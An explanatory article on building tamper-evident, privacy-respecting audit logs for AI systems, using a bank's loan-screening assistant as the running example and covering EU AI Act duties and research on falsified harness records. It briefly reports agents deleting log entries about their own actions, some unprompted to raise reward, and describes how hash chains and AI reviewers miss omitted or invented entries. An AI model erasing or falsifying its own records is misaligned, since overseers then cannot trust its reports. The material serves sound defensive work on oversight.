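# Designing AI audit logs that are useful to overseers and safe from attackers

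## What an AI audit log is, who reads it and who attacks it

An AI audit log is a time-ordered set of records that lets someone establish later what an AI system did. Each entry, or event record, covers one event, such as a prompt that a person typed, an answer that the model gave, a call to a database or another tool, or a human decision to approve or overrule the result. Audit logs are much older than AI. NIST's *audit log*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines one as "a chronological record of system activities". A companion entry, NIST's *audit trail*, adds that the purpose is to reconstruct the sequence of activities that led to a particular event.

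AI makes such logs both more necessary and more sensitive. An investigator can often work out what a conventional program did by reading its code, but a language model's answer depends on the exact text it was given, and without that text the investigator has little evidence. The same text may contain somebody's salary, illness or password. Even so, laws such as the EU AI Act increasingly require AI logs. The Act's logging duties begin to apply in December 2027, according to *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026).

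### A loan-screening assistant and one of its records

A bank might use an AI assistant to screen loan applications. The assistant reads each application, fetches a credit report, compares the figures with the bank's lending policy and recommends what a loan officer should do. Under the AI Act, the company that developed the assistant is its provider, and the bank, which uses it under its own authority, is its deployer. Software called the harness runs the model, calls tools for it and usually writes the log.

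The bank handles 10,000 applications a day. Each one produces about 20 events, from the arrival of the form through the credit check and the model's answers to the officer's decision and the letter to the applicant. That makes 200,000 events a day, or 36 million in the 180 days that Microsoft keeps audit logs of its Copilot assistant by default. If an event takes up 4 KB on average, the whole log comes to about 144 GB. It would fit on a memory stick, so it is easy for the bank to store but also easy to steal.

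One of those 36 million records might look like this:

```
{
  "event":       "2026-03-04/083417",
  "time":        "2026-03-04T10:02:14Z",
  "writer":      "harness/3.2",
  "type":        "model_output",
  "severity":    "normal",
  "application": "A-58213",
  "model":       "loan-screen/2026-02-11",
  "policy":      "lending-policy/7",
  "input":       "Check affordability. Income 31,200 a year,
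                  rent 980 a month, new repayment 216 a month.",
  "output":      "Refer to loan officer. Rent and repayment take
                  46% of income. Policy limit is 40%."
}
```

The layout is close to the one in the ISO/IEC (2025) draft standard on AI system logging, which lists a timestamp, a source identifier, an event type code, the data itself and a severity level. (The draft had reached its final voting stage by June 2026 but was not yet finished, according to *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026).) The application number links this record to the other 19 about the same person. The version numbers let an investigator find the model and policy in force that morning.

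Real systems differ most in how they treat the input and output fields. Microsoft's audit records for Copilot include the user, the time, the files that the assistant read and the model's name and version, but the messages field holds only identifiers of the prompt and response, so an investigator has to find the text in another store. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, a set of common field names that developers can adopt for logging calls to AI models, leaves out the text of prompts and outputs unless developers switch it on. Each of these fields carries a warning that the content is likely to include personal data.

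The writer field is important because records from different systems can conflict. Zhao gives the example of a firm that claims a person approves every external email its AI agent sends. The agent's own log shows that a user clicked "confirm" before one of these emails was sent, but the firm's authorization server, which issues the actual permissions, has no record of a permission for that email. Anyone who read only the agent's log would conclude that the firm had followed its rule.

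### What overseers want from it

An overseer here is anyone who uses the log to check the system. The bank's log has at least four kinds of overseer, and a log that suits one may be nearly useless to another.

The bank's monitoring staff want early warning of changes. If the assistant referred 12% of applicants to a loan officer last week and refers 30% today, they need to know within hours. ISO/IEC's draft names several conditions that should trigger a log entry for monitoring, including unusual inputs, suspected attacks, unwanted bias and drift in the model's behaviour. Monitoring staff mostly need counts and codes quickly, and can usually do without the applicant's income.

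An auditor wants a sample of cases, and might pick 200 of the 1.8 million applications that the bank handles in 180 days and read all 20 records for each. To judge those cases, the auditor also needs to know how the bank had set up the assistant at the time. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a similar case, in which a bank's mortgage assistant steers a customer towards an unsuitable product and the complaint surfaces months later. The bank's investigators need the model version, the prompt templates and settings in use, the approvals behind the deployment and any emergency fixes. According to the paper, many organisations have that information scattered across experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads.

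However, an auditor who samples the log cannot find an application that the harness never logged. Zhao borrows a distinction from financial auditing between occurrence, meaning that the recorded events happened, and completeness, meaning that the record includes every event. A sample from the log can test occurrence, but to test completeness the auditor needs another list to compare the log against, such as the bank's register of outgoing letters.

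Regulators and courts want proof, often from a company with an interest in the outcome. Suppose a bank states that a loan officer reviewed every refusal in March. Under Zhao's rules, one authenticated refusal without a review contradicts that statement, provided the record that should show the review is complete for the period. Supporting the statement is much harder, because the bank must show that its records captured every refusal and that each one had a review. If a necessary record is missing, the claim is undecidable. Regulators therefore care about details that monitoring staff can mostly ignore, such as who wrote each record and who could have changed it since.

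Applicants whom the bank turned down want an explanation, including whether the assistant used the right income and which rule counted against them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers meet a similar need among AI agents' users by building interfaces through which they can inspect what an agent did for them. An applicant needs only about 20 of the 36 million records, in plain language, and must not see other people's records.

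### Who might attack it

Five threats matter for the design, and they call for different defences.

The first attacker is an outside thief who wants a copy of the log. The bank's log holds the finances of up to 1.8 million applicants in one searchable place. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) also lists the agent's intermediate reasoning and details of its access rights among the things that make a complete log a high-value target. Thieves have already taken stored prompts and outputs from AI services. A thief can copy the log without changing any records, so a check for tampering won't detect the theft.

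Second, an insider with legitimate access may read records without a good reason. For example, a loan officer might look up a neighbour, or an engineer with access for debugging might search for a celebrity.

Third, an insider may alter records. An officer who approved a friend's loan against the assistant's advice might want to delete one event or change a "46%" to a "36%". Either would be a small change among 36 million records, and the officer may know the system well.

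Fourth, the operator of the log may have a reason to hide a fault. For example, the bank might discover that its assistant misread part-time income for three weeks and wrongly refused hundreds of people. The bank runs the servers and holds the passwords, backups and any secret keys, so it can rewrite three weeks of records and alter every internal safeguard to match. Defences that work well against a dishonest employee can fail completely here, because the employer controls them.

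Finally, the AI system being logged may be able to change its own log, which is why NIST's cybersecurity centre has called for logging that agent systems cannot tamper with.

### Four properties that pull against each other

A log that serves these overseers and withstands these attackers needs to be complete, unaltered, confidential and deletable on schedule.

A log is complete if it records every relevant event and each record has the fields an overseer will need. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a log that notes an agent's database call but omits the query and the result, so nobody can reconstruct the event. The paper also shows that one missing field can make a whole class of rules impossible to check, however many events the log contains. For example, if the bank's harness never records the officer's review, overseers can't tell from the rest of the log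 whether the review took place.

Large vendors' audit logs can have gaps too. In August 2025, Microsoft 365 for IT Pros (2025) reported that Microsoft had closed one in Copilot's audit records. The site tested the fix by asking Copilot to summarise a document without linking to it or listing it as a reference, and found that the audit record now named the file.

A log is unaltered if every record is still as the harness wrote it. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) finds that most agents write their logs to a simple file that a malicious add-on can overwrite, although operating systems have long offered files that allow new entries but not changes to old ones. Nian and colleagues found cryptographic or other tamper-evident protection in only two of the approaches they surveyed.

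Confidentiality means that people can read only the records they need for their work. Deletion on schedule means that when a record's retention period ends, in this case after 180 days, the bank can remove it everywhere, including from backups and from copies it has given to others.

Nian and colleagues leave privacy out of their definition of an auditable system and treat it as a constraint on the design. This is reasonable if the only question is whether an auditor can reach a verdict, but it seems too narrow for the bank. A log could meet all their conditions and still be the most damaging file the bank could lose, and a bank that fears losing its log has a strong incentive to record less.

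The most direct conflict is over content. In the record above, the input field lets an applicant discover that the assistant used last year's income, but it is also the field a thief would want most. Replacing the text with an identifier, as Microsoft does, forces a thief to break into a second store, but it also makes the investigation depend on that store. If the bank deletes messages after 30 days and log entries after 180, each entry will spend its last five months pointing to a deleted message.

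To guard against dishonest insiders, the bank wants a log from which nobody can remove a record unnoticed. But the bank itself must delete 200,000 records on day 181 and every day after that. An auditor who finds a gap must then be able to tell a scheduled deletion from a cover-up, which requires evidence that outlasts the deleted records without revealing their contents.

The best protection against a bank altering its own log is for someone else to hold evidence of the original. If that evidence is a full copy, thieves have a second target and the bank has a second place from which it must delete records on time. Much of the engineering of audit logs therefore goes into giving outsiders evidence that is far smaller than a copy but still enough to reveal a change.

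### The basic cryptographic tools

Four standard tools do most of this work. They are easy to confuse, and each protects against less than people often assume.

A hash function turns a record of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash, that serves as the record's fingerprint. Changing one character of the record produces a completely different hash. If an insider edits "46%" to "36%", the record no longer matches the hash that the bank computed in March. But computing a hash requires no secret, so the insider can replace the old hash as well. The comparison only helps if an earlier hash survives somewhere the insider cannot reach. transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures*, a guide to tamper-evident logs, makes the same point about a dishonest operator, who could change a record and then recompute every hash in the log. An auditor without an older hash could not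 detect the change.

A message authentication code, or MAC, is a tag that only someone with a secret key can compute for a record. An insider without the key can change the record but cannot produce the matching tag. Checking a tag takes the same key as making one, so if the bank gives a regulator the key to verify the log, the regulator could also forge it. A court could not then tell from the tag whether the bank or the regulator had written a disputed record.

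A digital signature solves that problem with a pair of keys. The signer signs with a private key, and anyone can use the matching public key to check the signature without being able to create one. A regulator can therefore verify the bank's signed records, and the bank cannot easily deny having signed them. But the bank can still sign a false record because, as *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains, a seal like this shows only that the record has not changed since someone wrote it.

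Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. A thief who copies 144 GB of encrypted records but not the key gets nothing useful. Encryption doesn't protect against the loan officer whose account has permission to decrypt the records, or a thief who logs in with that officer's password. It also doesn't prevent deletion, since a person can delete a file without being able to read it.

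## What the law requires to be recorded and what overseers need

Cryptography protects what the harness records, but overseers also need those records to contain the right information. In the European Union, the AI Act sets a minimum for what must be recorded. The bank's loan-screening assistant would count as high-risk because Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses, includes credit assessment, as the National Law Review notes. A separate list, Annex I, covers AI in products already subject to EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

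### The logging duty in Article 12

Article 12 of the Act (European Commission, *Article 12*) requires high-risk AI systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" over their lifetime. This is a design rule, so it falls mainly on the provider, which must build in logging before selling the system. The log must be able to capture events relevant to three purposes.

The first purpose is to identify situations in which the system may present a risk or has undergone a substantial modification. At the bank, a jump in refusals for applicants from one district could be such a situation. The second is to help the provider keep checking the system after it goes on sale, which the Act calls post-market monitoring. If the assistant misreads part-time income at six banks, the provider can spot the pattern only if the banks' logs contain enough detail to compare. The last purpose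 is to let the deployer monitor the system in daily use. datenschutz notizen, a data-protection blog, gives the example of a bank that uses AI for credit scoring. If the log records who reviewed a decision and when, the bank can check whether staff really assess the AI's recommendations or approve them automatically.

For most systems, Article 12 contains nothing more specific. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as comparing faces from a street camera with a watchlist. The logs of these systems must include at least:

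- the date and time at which each use started and ended
- the reference database against which the system checked the input
- the input data that led to a match
- the identity of the people who verified the result.

A man stopped by police because of a false match could use such a log to find out which image triggered the match, which watchlist the police were using and who confirmed the result. The list of required records doesn't include input that matched nobody, so the log can leave out most passers-by. But investigators may then have nothing to examine when the system misses someone it should have recognised.

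### When the duties begin

The logging duties for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. Shortly before that date, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the start to 2 December 2027 for these systems, which include the bank's assistant, and to 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. According to the regulation's preamble, the start was delayed because technical standards and national authorities were not ready in time.

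If a high-risk system is already on the market when the rules begin to apply, the Act covers it only once its design changes significantly. The exemption extends to new units of the same model, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private bank that buys the loan assistant in 2027 could therefore run it for years without a log that meets Article 12, as long as the provider doesn't change the design significantly. Providers tend to update AI systems often, so the exemption may not last long. But the amended article doesn't define a significant change, and a provider could argue that a new model version is routine maintenance.

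### Six months for logs and ten years for documents

Article 19 requires providers to keep automatically generated logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 19*). Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for deployers (European Commission, *Article 26*). Other laws, particularly data protection law, can change the period. Providers and deployers each have to keep only the logs they control, so if the bank runs the harness and the provider hosts the model, an investigator may need records from both.

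The bank keeps its log for 180 days, but six calendar months last 181 to 184 days, depending on the starting date. A 180-day setting would therefore delete each record one to four days early. Banks must also keep these logs as part of the documentation that EU financial services law requires, which may mean keeping them for longer.

Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 18*, a provider must keep its technical documentation, quality-management documents and conformity papers available to authorities for ten years after the system goes on the market. These documents describe how the provider designed and tested the system, not what it did in a particular case. If the loan assistant went on sale in January 2028, the provider would have to keep its test results available until January 2038. But the bank could delete the log of a February 2028 refusal by autumn 2028, unless another law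 required it to keep the log.

Compliance guides can get these periods wrong. A guide at agentliability-eu.pages.dev places the six-month rule in Article 26(5), but it is in Article 26(6). The guide also adds a one-year minimum for public authorities and EU institutions, which Article 26 does not contain.

### What the Act leaves open

Articles 12, 19 and 26 don't prescribe a format, a level of detail or any protection against tampering. A provider could argue that a log with one line per application is enough, and a regulator would have to show that the missing details were relevant to one of the three purposes. The general cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 may extend to the log, but Article 12 doesn't rule out keeping the log in a text file that any administrator can edit.

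Technical standards may settle some of this. A provider that follows a standard harmonised under the Act is presumed to meet the matching legal requirement. Two draft standards cover logging. The European draft, EN 18229-1, is a candidate for harmonisation and refers to an international draft, ISO/IEC 24970, for help with design. Voting on an earlier version of the international draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (2026), ended in February 2026. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, an entry on a site that tracks technology standards, still lists the international text as a final draft. The European draft is less advanced and had only reached public enquiry by June, according to Smith. The British version, BSI's *BS EN 18229-1 AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), is a draft dated 28 May.

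*EU AI Act* (2025), by the German engineering association VDE, summarizes the draft international standard as it stood in December 2025. Under the draft, routine operation, automated monitoring and human intervention all trigger logging. The draft includes a sample data structure but doesn't require providers to use it. Two providers could therefore both follow the standard and still produce logs that an auditor can't read with the same software.

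In VDE's outline, much of the information to be logged concerns errors, such as error codes, failed operations, retries, fallbacks and recovery steps. This would help an engineer find out why a system crashed. It would be less useful for explaining a wrong decision made while every component worked normally, and disputes about loans are probably more often about decisions of that kind.

### The fields an investigator needs

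Suppose the applicant in case A-58213 complains. The assistant referred her to a loan officer for exceeding the affordability limit, and the officer refused the loan nine seconds later. The assistant had used an income of 31,200, but she earns 36,600 and wrote that on the form. At her actual income, her rent and repayment take 39% of what she earns, which is within the 40% limit.

The investigator has to find out where the wrong figure came from, whether the officer could have noticed it, and how many other people the same fault affected. The table lists the fields that would help.

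| Field | What it would contain in this case | What the investigator learns |
|---|---|---|
| Model and configuration version | Model of 11 February; prompt template 14; income taken from the customer database | Whether the assistant ran as the bank had approved it |
| Input | The prompt, with an income of 31,200 | Which figures the assistant used |
| Retrieved data | A customer record from April 2025 showing 31,200 | Where the wrong figure came from |
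| Tool calls and results | A database lookup and a credit check, both successful | Whether a tool failed or returned someone else's data |
| Output | "Refer to loan officer", with the 46% calculation | Whether the assistant's arithmetic was right |
| Policy decision | Affordability rule, version 7: limit exceeded | Which rule counted against her |
| Human action and reason | Officer 117 refused the loan: "Over policy limit" | Who made the decision and on what grounds |
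| Linking identifiers | The application number, and the number of the event that each record responds to | Which records belong together |

Without shared identifiers, an investigator would have to match the officer's refusal to the assistant's recommendation by time alone, and the bank logs an average of about 140 events a minute. The identifiers are easy to neglect because they contain no information about the loan.

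### Three levels of detail

The bank could store these fields at three levels of detail: metadata only (times, versions, identifiers and outcome codes), metadata plus a hash of each text, or the full text. If the metadata takes up 500 bytes per event, the sizes compare as follows.

| Level of detail | Size of the log over 180 days | What a thief would get |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata only | 18 GB | Which applications the bank handled, when and with what result |
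| Metadata with content hashes | About 20 GB | The same, plus a way to test guesses about the content |
| Full content | 144 GB | The finances of up to 1.8 million applicants |

With only metadata, the investigator in case A-58213 can confirm that the assistant was running the approved model, that the database lookup succeeded, and that the officer took nine seconds. But she can't see which income the assistant used, so she can't decide whether the complaint is justified. Metadata is much better for finding patterns, such as a sudden rise in referrals.

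Hashes let the investigator test a theory. If she suspects that the assistant used last year's income, she can rebuild the prompt with 31,200 in it and compare its hash with the one in the log. A match would confirm her suspicion. But a single extra space produces a different hash, so she needs the exact prompt template and every other figure in the prompt. She could look for other victims by rebuilding prompts from the bank's stored application forms and checking which hashes don't match, but she couldn't tell a mismatch caused by a wrong income from one caused by a rounded rent.

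A thief can test guesses too. If the thief knows the template and tries 1,000 possible incomes, 300 rents and 1,000 repayments, there are 300 million combinations, which a modern graphics card can hash in about a second. The bank can prevent this by adding a long random value to each text before hashing it and storing that value elsewhere. The investigator then needs the random value as well, and if the bank loses it, no one can use the hash.

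With the full content, the investigator can compare the form, the customer record and the prompt. She sees that the income was 36,600 on the form but 31,200 in the database, and that the harness put the database figure into the prompt. She can then search for every application in which the two incomes differed and calculate which of those people would have been within the limit. Only this level makes that search reliable, and the search matters more than the original complaint if the fault affected hundreds of people.

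For decisions that can seriously harm someone, the bank therefore needs to keep the text. It could store the text separately, with stricter access than the main log, as long as it keeps both for the same length of time.

### Two proposed formats

Ojewale and colleagues propose a split of this kind. Small pieces of code called emitters send events to a shared audit trail whenever something happens to the model. While the system is in use, those events can hold hashes and redacted summaries that point to fuller, more tightly controlled logs. Each event has the same core fields, including the time, the person or system responsible, the type of event and identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment. Industries can add their own rules, such as requiring a recorded approval before deployment.

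The framework's main contribution is to cover the system's history as well as its individual answers. Emitters record training runs, test results, deployments and changes to settings. People add approvals, waivers of normal controls, and attestations, which are formal statements (for example, that a dataset's licence permits its use). Each of these human entries includes the decision's owner and a rationale or statement.

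In case A-58213, the investigator already knows that the harness gave the database priority over the form. The full text of the application cannot explain why, but the audit trail could show that an engineer made that change on 20 February, that a manager approved it to reduce typing errors, and that nobody repeated the affordability tests afterwards. Such changes are rare compared with loan applications, so recording them adds almost nothing to the size of the log.

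Ojewale and colleagues built a small open-source version to show that developers can add emitters with little new code. Their work does not cover confidentiality, and its two cases, a bank's mortgage assistant and a hospital's note-writing assistant, are invented. The paper therefore shows that the framework is feasible, but not that it makes real investigations faster or more accurate. The researchers also caution that a trail establishes the order of events but not their causes, so the bank would still have to interview the engineer and the manager.

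*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a more detailed format for recording the actions of AI agents. It is a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. Anyone can submit such a draft, and the IETF's page for the first version lists it as an individual submission with no place in its publication process. The draft carries the standard warning that it should be cited only as work in progress. The second version, from August 2026, expires in February 2027.

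Every record in Sharif's format has a timestamp, identifiers for the agent and the session, the agent's version, one of seven action types, and one of five outcomes, such as "success", "denied" or "escalated". It also has a hash of the previous record, which helps reveal later changes. The draft forbids raw inputs and outputs in the log and uses hashes instead. A developer who needs the text for debugging must keep it in a separate system, linked by the record's identifier.

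Another required field shows whether the harness wrote the record before, during or after the action, because a record written afterwards can't prove that anyone checked the action in advance. For high-risk systems, the draft requires a record before any action that changes something outside the agent, such as sending a message, and expects a second record of the result. If the assistant sent the refusal letter itself, the log would contain the authorisation to send it and then confirmation that it went out. Keeping both records seems worth the extra storage for letters and payments, where people often dispute the order of events.

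Other choices in the draft are less useful to an investigator. It makes the agent's version compulsory but the language model's identifier optional, even though a change of model could alter thousands of decisions. The draft is also an unreliable guide to the law. It gives August 2026 as the start date for high-risk systems, and it wrongly attributes to Article 12(2) a requirement to follow recognised standards.

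### Recording what people did

Most of these fields describe the AI system, but the bank's officer made the final decision. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), argues that logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors are not enough to comply with Article 12 when people and AI work together on high-risk decisions. It attributes many serious failures to confusion over who was responsible, people delegating too much to the system, or checks that nobody carried out properly.

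The paper proposes a minimum set of six things to record. At the bank, they might look like this:

- **Authority transitions:** the moment when the decision passed from the assistant to the officer.
- **Declared and observed role:** the bank describes the assistant as an adviser, but if officers follow 99% of its recommendations, it is close to making the decisions.
- **Oversight checkpoints:** the points at which an officer had to check something, and whether the officer did.
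- **Repair episodes:** cases in which someone noticed a mistake and corrected it, for example by entering the right income and running the check again.
- **Grounding signals:** evidence that the officer and the assistant were working from the same facts.
- **Final decision ownership:** the person who was responsible for the refusal.

A record of the officer's decision in case A-58213 could cover several of these in a few lines:

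```
{
  "event":        "2026-03-04/083438",
  "time":         "2026-03-04T10:02:23Z",
  "writer":       "loan-desk/5.1",
  "type":         "human_decision",
  "application":  "A-58213",
  "responds_to":  "2026-03-04/083417",
  "reviewer":     "officer-117",
  "shown":        ["recommendation"],
  "opened":       [],
  "action":       "refuse",
  "reason":       "Over policy limit"
}
```

The investigator can answer the second question from the empty "opened" field. The officer never opened the application form, the only place the correct income appeared, so could not have noticed the mistake. If most officers' records look like this, the fault lies more with the screen, which shows the recommendation without the evidence, than with officer 117.

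The paper's practical argument is therefore convincing, at least for decisions like this one, but its legal argument is weaker. Article 12 explicitly requires the names of the people who verified a result only for remote biometric identification, which suggests that lawmakers chose not to require them elsewhere. But a bank can hardly monitor how the assistant operates in practice without knowing whether officers check its work, and datenschutz notizen reads the article in roughly that way. The evidence is also limited, since neither of the paper's examples measures how much the extra records would help investigators. One is an invented hiring process, and the other is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for its chatbot's wrong advice to a customer.

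The extra work for officers looks modest. If the assistant refers 12% of the bank's 10,000 daily applications, officers make 1,200 decisions a day. Typing a reason might take 30 seconds per decision, which adds up to 10 hours a day across the whole bank. The software can record the other fields automatically.

The effect on staff is a more serious objection. Employers could also use a log of how long each officer spends on each case, and which documents they open, to rank employees. Officers who know this may open every document without reading it, or paste in the same reason each time. The record would then be more reliable evidence of a bad review than of a good one, because an officer who never opened the form can't have checked it, but one who opened it may not have read it. The records are also personal data about the officers. Article 26 requires employers to inform affected workers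 and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work, although it doesn't limit what the log may record about them.

To give staff some protection, Sharif's draft recommends recording a pseudonym or job title instead of a name when someone overrides the agent. A pseudonym is much more useful to an investigator, because the title "loan officer" would not show that one person had approved 400 recommendations in a row. But the draft's field for human action appears only when someone intervenes or overrides the agent. It would not record an officer accepting a recommendation, which is when an overseer most needs to know whether anyone checked it.

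As a reasonable compromise, the bank could record what the officer saw and opened, the decision and a short reason, all under a pseudonym that only investigators can link to a name. Keystrokes, screen recordings and webcam images would reveal far more about the officer but add little about the loan. The bank could also bar managers from using the log to assess performance, which would give officers less reason to fake a review.

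## Who writes the record and how gaps are found

The right fields are useful only if the software fills them in accurately every time. At the bank, that software is mostly the harness. Suppose that on 4 March it failed to record three refusals. The log is a hash chain, in which each entry's hash also covers the hash before it, so changing a stored record would break a link. The three refusals never entered the chain, so their absence breaks no link. An auditor who checks the chain against a hash saved that evening can confirm that nobody has changed the log since, but can't tell from this check that the refusals are missing.

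Zhao proves that sealing the log can't fix this. Two different versions of March at the bank could produce identical logs, including the signatures. In one, an officer reviewed every refusal. In the other, one extra refusal went out without a review, and the harness left it out of the log. Any rule that uses only the log must give the same verdict on both versions. The claim that officers reviewed every refusal is true in the first and false in the second, so the only safe verdict is that the log is not enough to decide. Lodging hashes with an outsider doesn't help, because they cover only the records that the harness wrote. To support the claim, the bank needs evidence from a writer that neither the harness nor the team running it controls.

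### Ordinary ways to lose a record

Gaps can also arise by accident, because two programs that write to the same file at the same moment can damage or overwrite each other's entries. In tests for *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026), a log silently lost 9.66% of its records when two programs wrote to it at once, and 31.32% when eight did. The bank's harness and its loan-desk software both write to the bank's log, so the bank would need storage that writes their entries one at a time.

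A crash can also remove the end of a log. *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) points out that a hash chain that has lost its newest entries still verifies, because the remaining links are unbroken. The paper adds that several published designs let an agent keep working when logging fails. A system could instead refuse any action it can't record. If the bank's log storage failed for ten minutes, about 70 loan applications would have to wait, which seems acceptable. A hospital might decide differently about an assistant that handles emergencies.

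*Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) cites some agents that deleted log entries about their own actions when asked to, and others that did so unprompted when it raised their reward.

### False and missing records in real harnesses

*Hearsay*, a study by Dai and colleagues, provides the most detailed evidence on how harnesses record their own work. It is named after the courtroom rule that a party's account of its own conduct doesn't prove what the party did.

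The study first examined 16 agent frameworks, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. None kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework. Three kept an append-only log, but the framework wrote it, and the other thirteen had no such log. An AI model made these judgements by reading the source code, and had to quote a file and line for each one. A model from a second company agreed on 15 of the 16 verdicts and gave partial credit on the last. The study's human annotators didn't check this finding.

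Next, the researchers added a hash chain to aider, a coding harness, and made the harness write false records. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model. In another 14 it added a passage the model had never written, which reported that every test had passed. The hash chain verified on all 28 runs.

Another coding harness, SWE-agent, left model replies out of its records without any interference. It accepts only one tool call per reply. If the model sends several, SWE-agent refuses them and asks for a single call, but saves neither the reply nor its own refusal. For this and similar reasons, its records of 28 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 lacked 37 of 412 tool calls, with at least one missing from 19 of the runs.

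A loan assistant might ask for credit reports on both the applicant and her husband in one reply. If the bank's harness worked like SWE-agent, the log would show only a later request for the applicant's report, and an investigator would not know that the assistant had also tried to get her husband's.

Such faults were uncommon in the other harnesses. Of 365 unaltered records from the five harnesses the researchers ran, 33 would have misled a reader, nearly all of them from SWE-agent. But nothing in those 33 records distinguished them from the others.

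### Whether a careful reader can tell

An agent's record is very useful to an auditor, provided it is true. Dai and colleagues gave AI models from three companies the records of coding runs and asked them to name the software fault that the agent had worked on. With the record, the models named it in 91%, 74% and 81% of runs. With only the finished code, none named it in more than 17%.

The models were much worse at judging whether a record was true. The researchers copied 115 records and carefully removed, rewrote or invented one entry in each copy. The models and a panel of 20 people then judged the originals and the copies separately.

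| Reader | Altered records flagged | Clean records flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| Human panel (majority of three) | 37% | 10% |

Gemini caught the most alterations, but it also flagged two in five unaltered records. At these rates, if the bank's auditor sampled 200 records and four had been altered, Claude would flag two of the four, along with about 10 unaltered records. Gemini would flag three or four, along with about 80 unaltered records.

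Missing replies were even harder to notice. When the researchers asked Claude whether aider's records were faithful, it objected to 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply, but also to 5 of the 13 faithful ones. It objected to the invented passage in all 14 records that contained it, but when asked only what had happened during the run, it quoted that passage as the agent's own report every time. A stronger model might catch more invented passages, but no reader can notice an omission that leaves the rest of the record consistent.

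The three models also overrated their evidence. Each had to say which of its quotations rested on something other than the agent's own words. The share each model claimed was 18 to 55 percentage points higher than the share a mechanical check supported. An auditor who uses an AI model to review the bank's log should therefore not rely on the model's account of how well it has verified a finding.

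### What a second record reveals

To fix this, the researchers kept a second record outside the harness. One program sat between the harness and the model and logged every request and reply. Another logged the programs the agent started and the files it changed. Software then compared the two records. Entries missing from the harness's record were omissions, and entries found only in the harness's record had been invented or changed.

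The comparison found the falsehood in all 28 of the aider runs that had passed the hash-chain check. In a stricter test, Dai and colleagues fixed every comparison rule before any of the records existed. The software then found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarm on 84 clean records. It reported missing tool calls in 15 of the 84, but those reports were correct because SWE-agent had dropped the calls. To check that the rules weren't too lax, the researchers also compared clean records with the second record of a different run, and the software flagged every pair.

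The software found 109 alterations in another 115 altered records, which the researchers had not used to develop the method. The false-alarm rate in this test is less certain because it depends on how well the rules exempt text that the harness adds, such as error messages. With the exemptions the researchers had specified beforehand, the software flagged 37 of the 115 unaltered originals. After they read the records and added more exemptions, it flagged one. A bank that introduced such a comparison would probably get many false alarms at first, while its staff learned what the harness adds.

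The researchers also gave an AI model the rules and the second record, and asked it to slip invented entries past the comparison. All 65 attempts with new wording failed, but all 35 that reused a genuine sentence from the same record succeeded against the original rules. Halfway through, they corrected one line so that a reused sentence no longer counted as genuine, and the corrected rules caught all 50 remaining attempts.

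A log of model traffic can also contain false information because the harness can alter what the model receives. In one test, a modified harness changed a failed software test to a pass before the result reached the model or the harness's record, so the log of model traffic contained the same false result. But the second record also held the test program's exit code, a number that signals success or failure, which revealed the change in all 11 runs where it occurred. If the bank's harness changed a credit score before passing it to the assistant, the prompts would contain the wrong score, and only the credit agency's records would show the right one.

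These results come from favourable conditions. The agents worked on 14 coding tasks for at most seven minutes each, in a sandbox that the researchers controlled. In the strictest test, the harness could reach the model only through the logging program. Each altered record contained a single careful change. A bank's harness might use several routes to the model, and its log might shorten or mask text, which would make exact matching harder. The second record would also omit officer 117's nine-second refusal, because that decision never passed through the model. The bank might also have a reason to falsify the second record, which the researchers did not.

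### Where to keep a second record

Several parties could write a second record, and each is in a position to capture a different part of what happened.

| Place | What it captures | What it misses | Who must be trusted | Extra sensitive copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Prompts and replies | What tools did; decisions by staff; calls to other providers' models | The provider | Full text of prompts and replies, held by another company |
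| Network gateway | Messages that pass through it, such as emails or model calls | Anything sent by another route; actions inside the machine | Whoever runs the gateway, often the bank's own IT staff | Anything from a list of recipients to the full text |
| Operating system | Programs started, files changed and connections opened | What happens on other machines; the reason for an action, unless it also captures prompts | The machine's administrators | File names and commands, and sometimes decrypted prompts |
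| Tool or database acted on | Requests received and results returned | Actions elsewhere | The tool's owner | Anything from hashes to full requests and results |

The model provider's copy is valuable because the bank can't change it. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's stored copies of all 708 model calls from their strictest test, and every one matched their own log exactly. But in a later test with two harnesses that received replies piece by piece, the provider returned copies of only 73% of the calls. If a bank asks its provider not to store prompts, to protect applicants' privacy, it loses this check.

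Recording at the operating system catches actions that the harness never reports. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that does this and slowed coding work by 2.9% on average. To link actions to the model's instructions, the tool intercepts prompts before encryption and replies after decryption. This creates a readable copy of text that the bank encrypts in transit.

AgentSight follows only the agent's own programs and looks for actions within half a second of a reply. If an agent schedules a job for midnight, the operating system starts the job hours later and AgentSight loses the link. To preserve it, *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) labels every file the agent writes, so a program that opens the file later inherits a link to the original prompt. The tool slowed work by up to 8%. It traced delayed actions correctly in two case studies, but the researchers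 haven't measured how often it makes false links or misses real ones.

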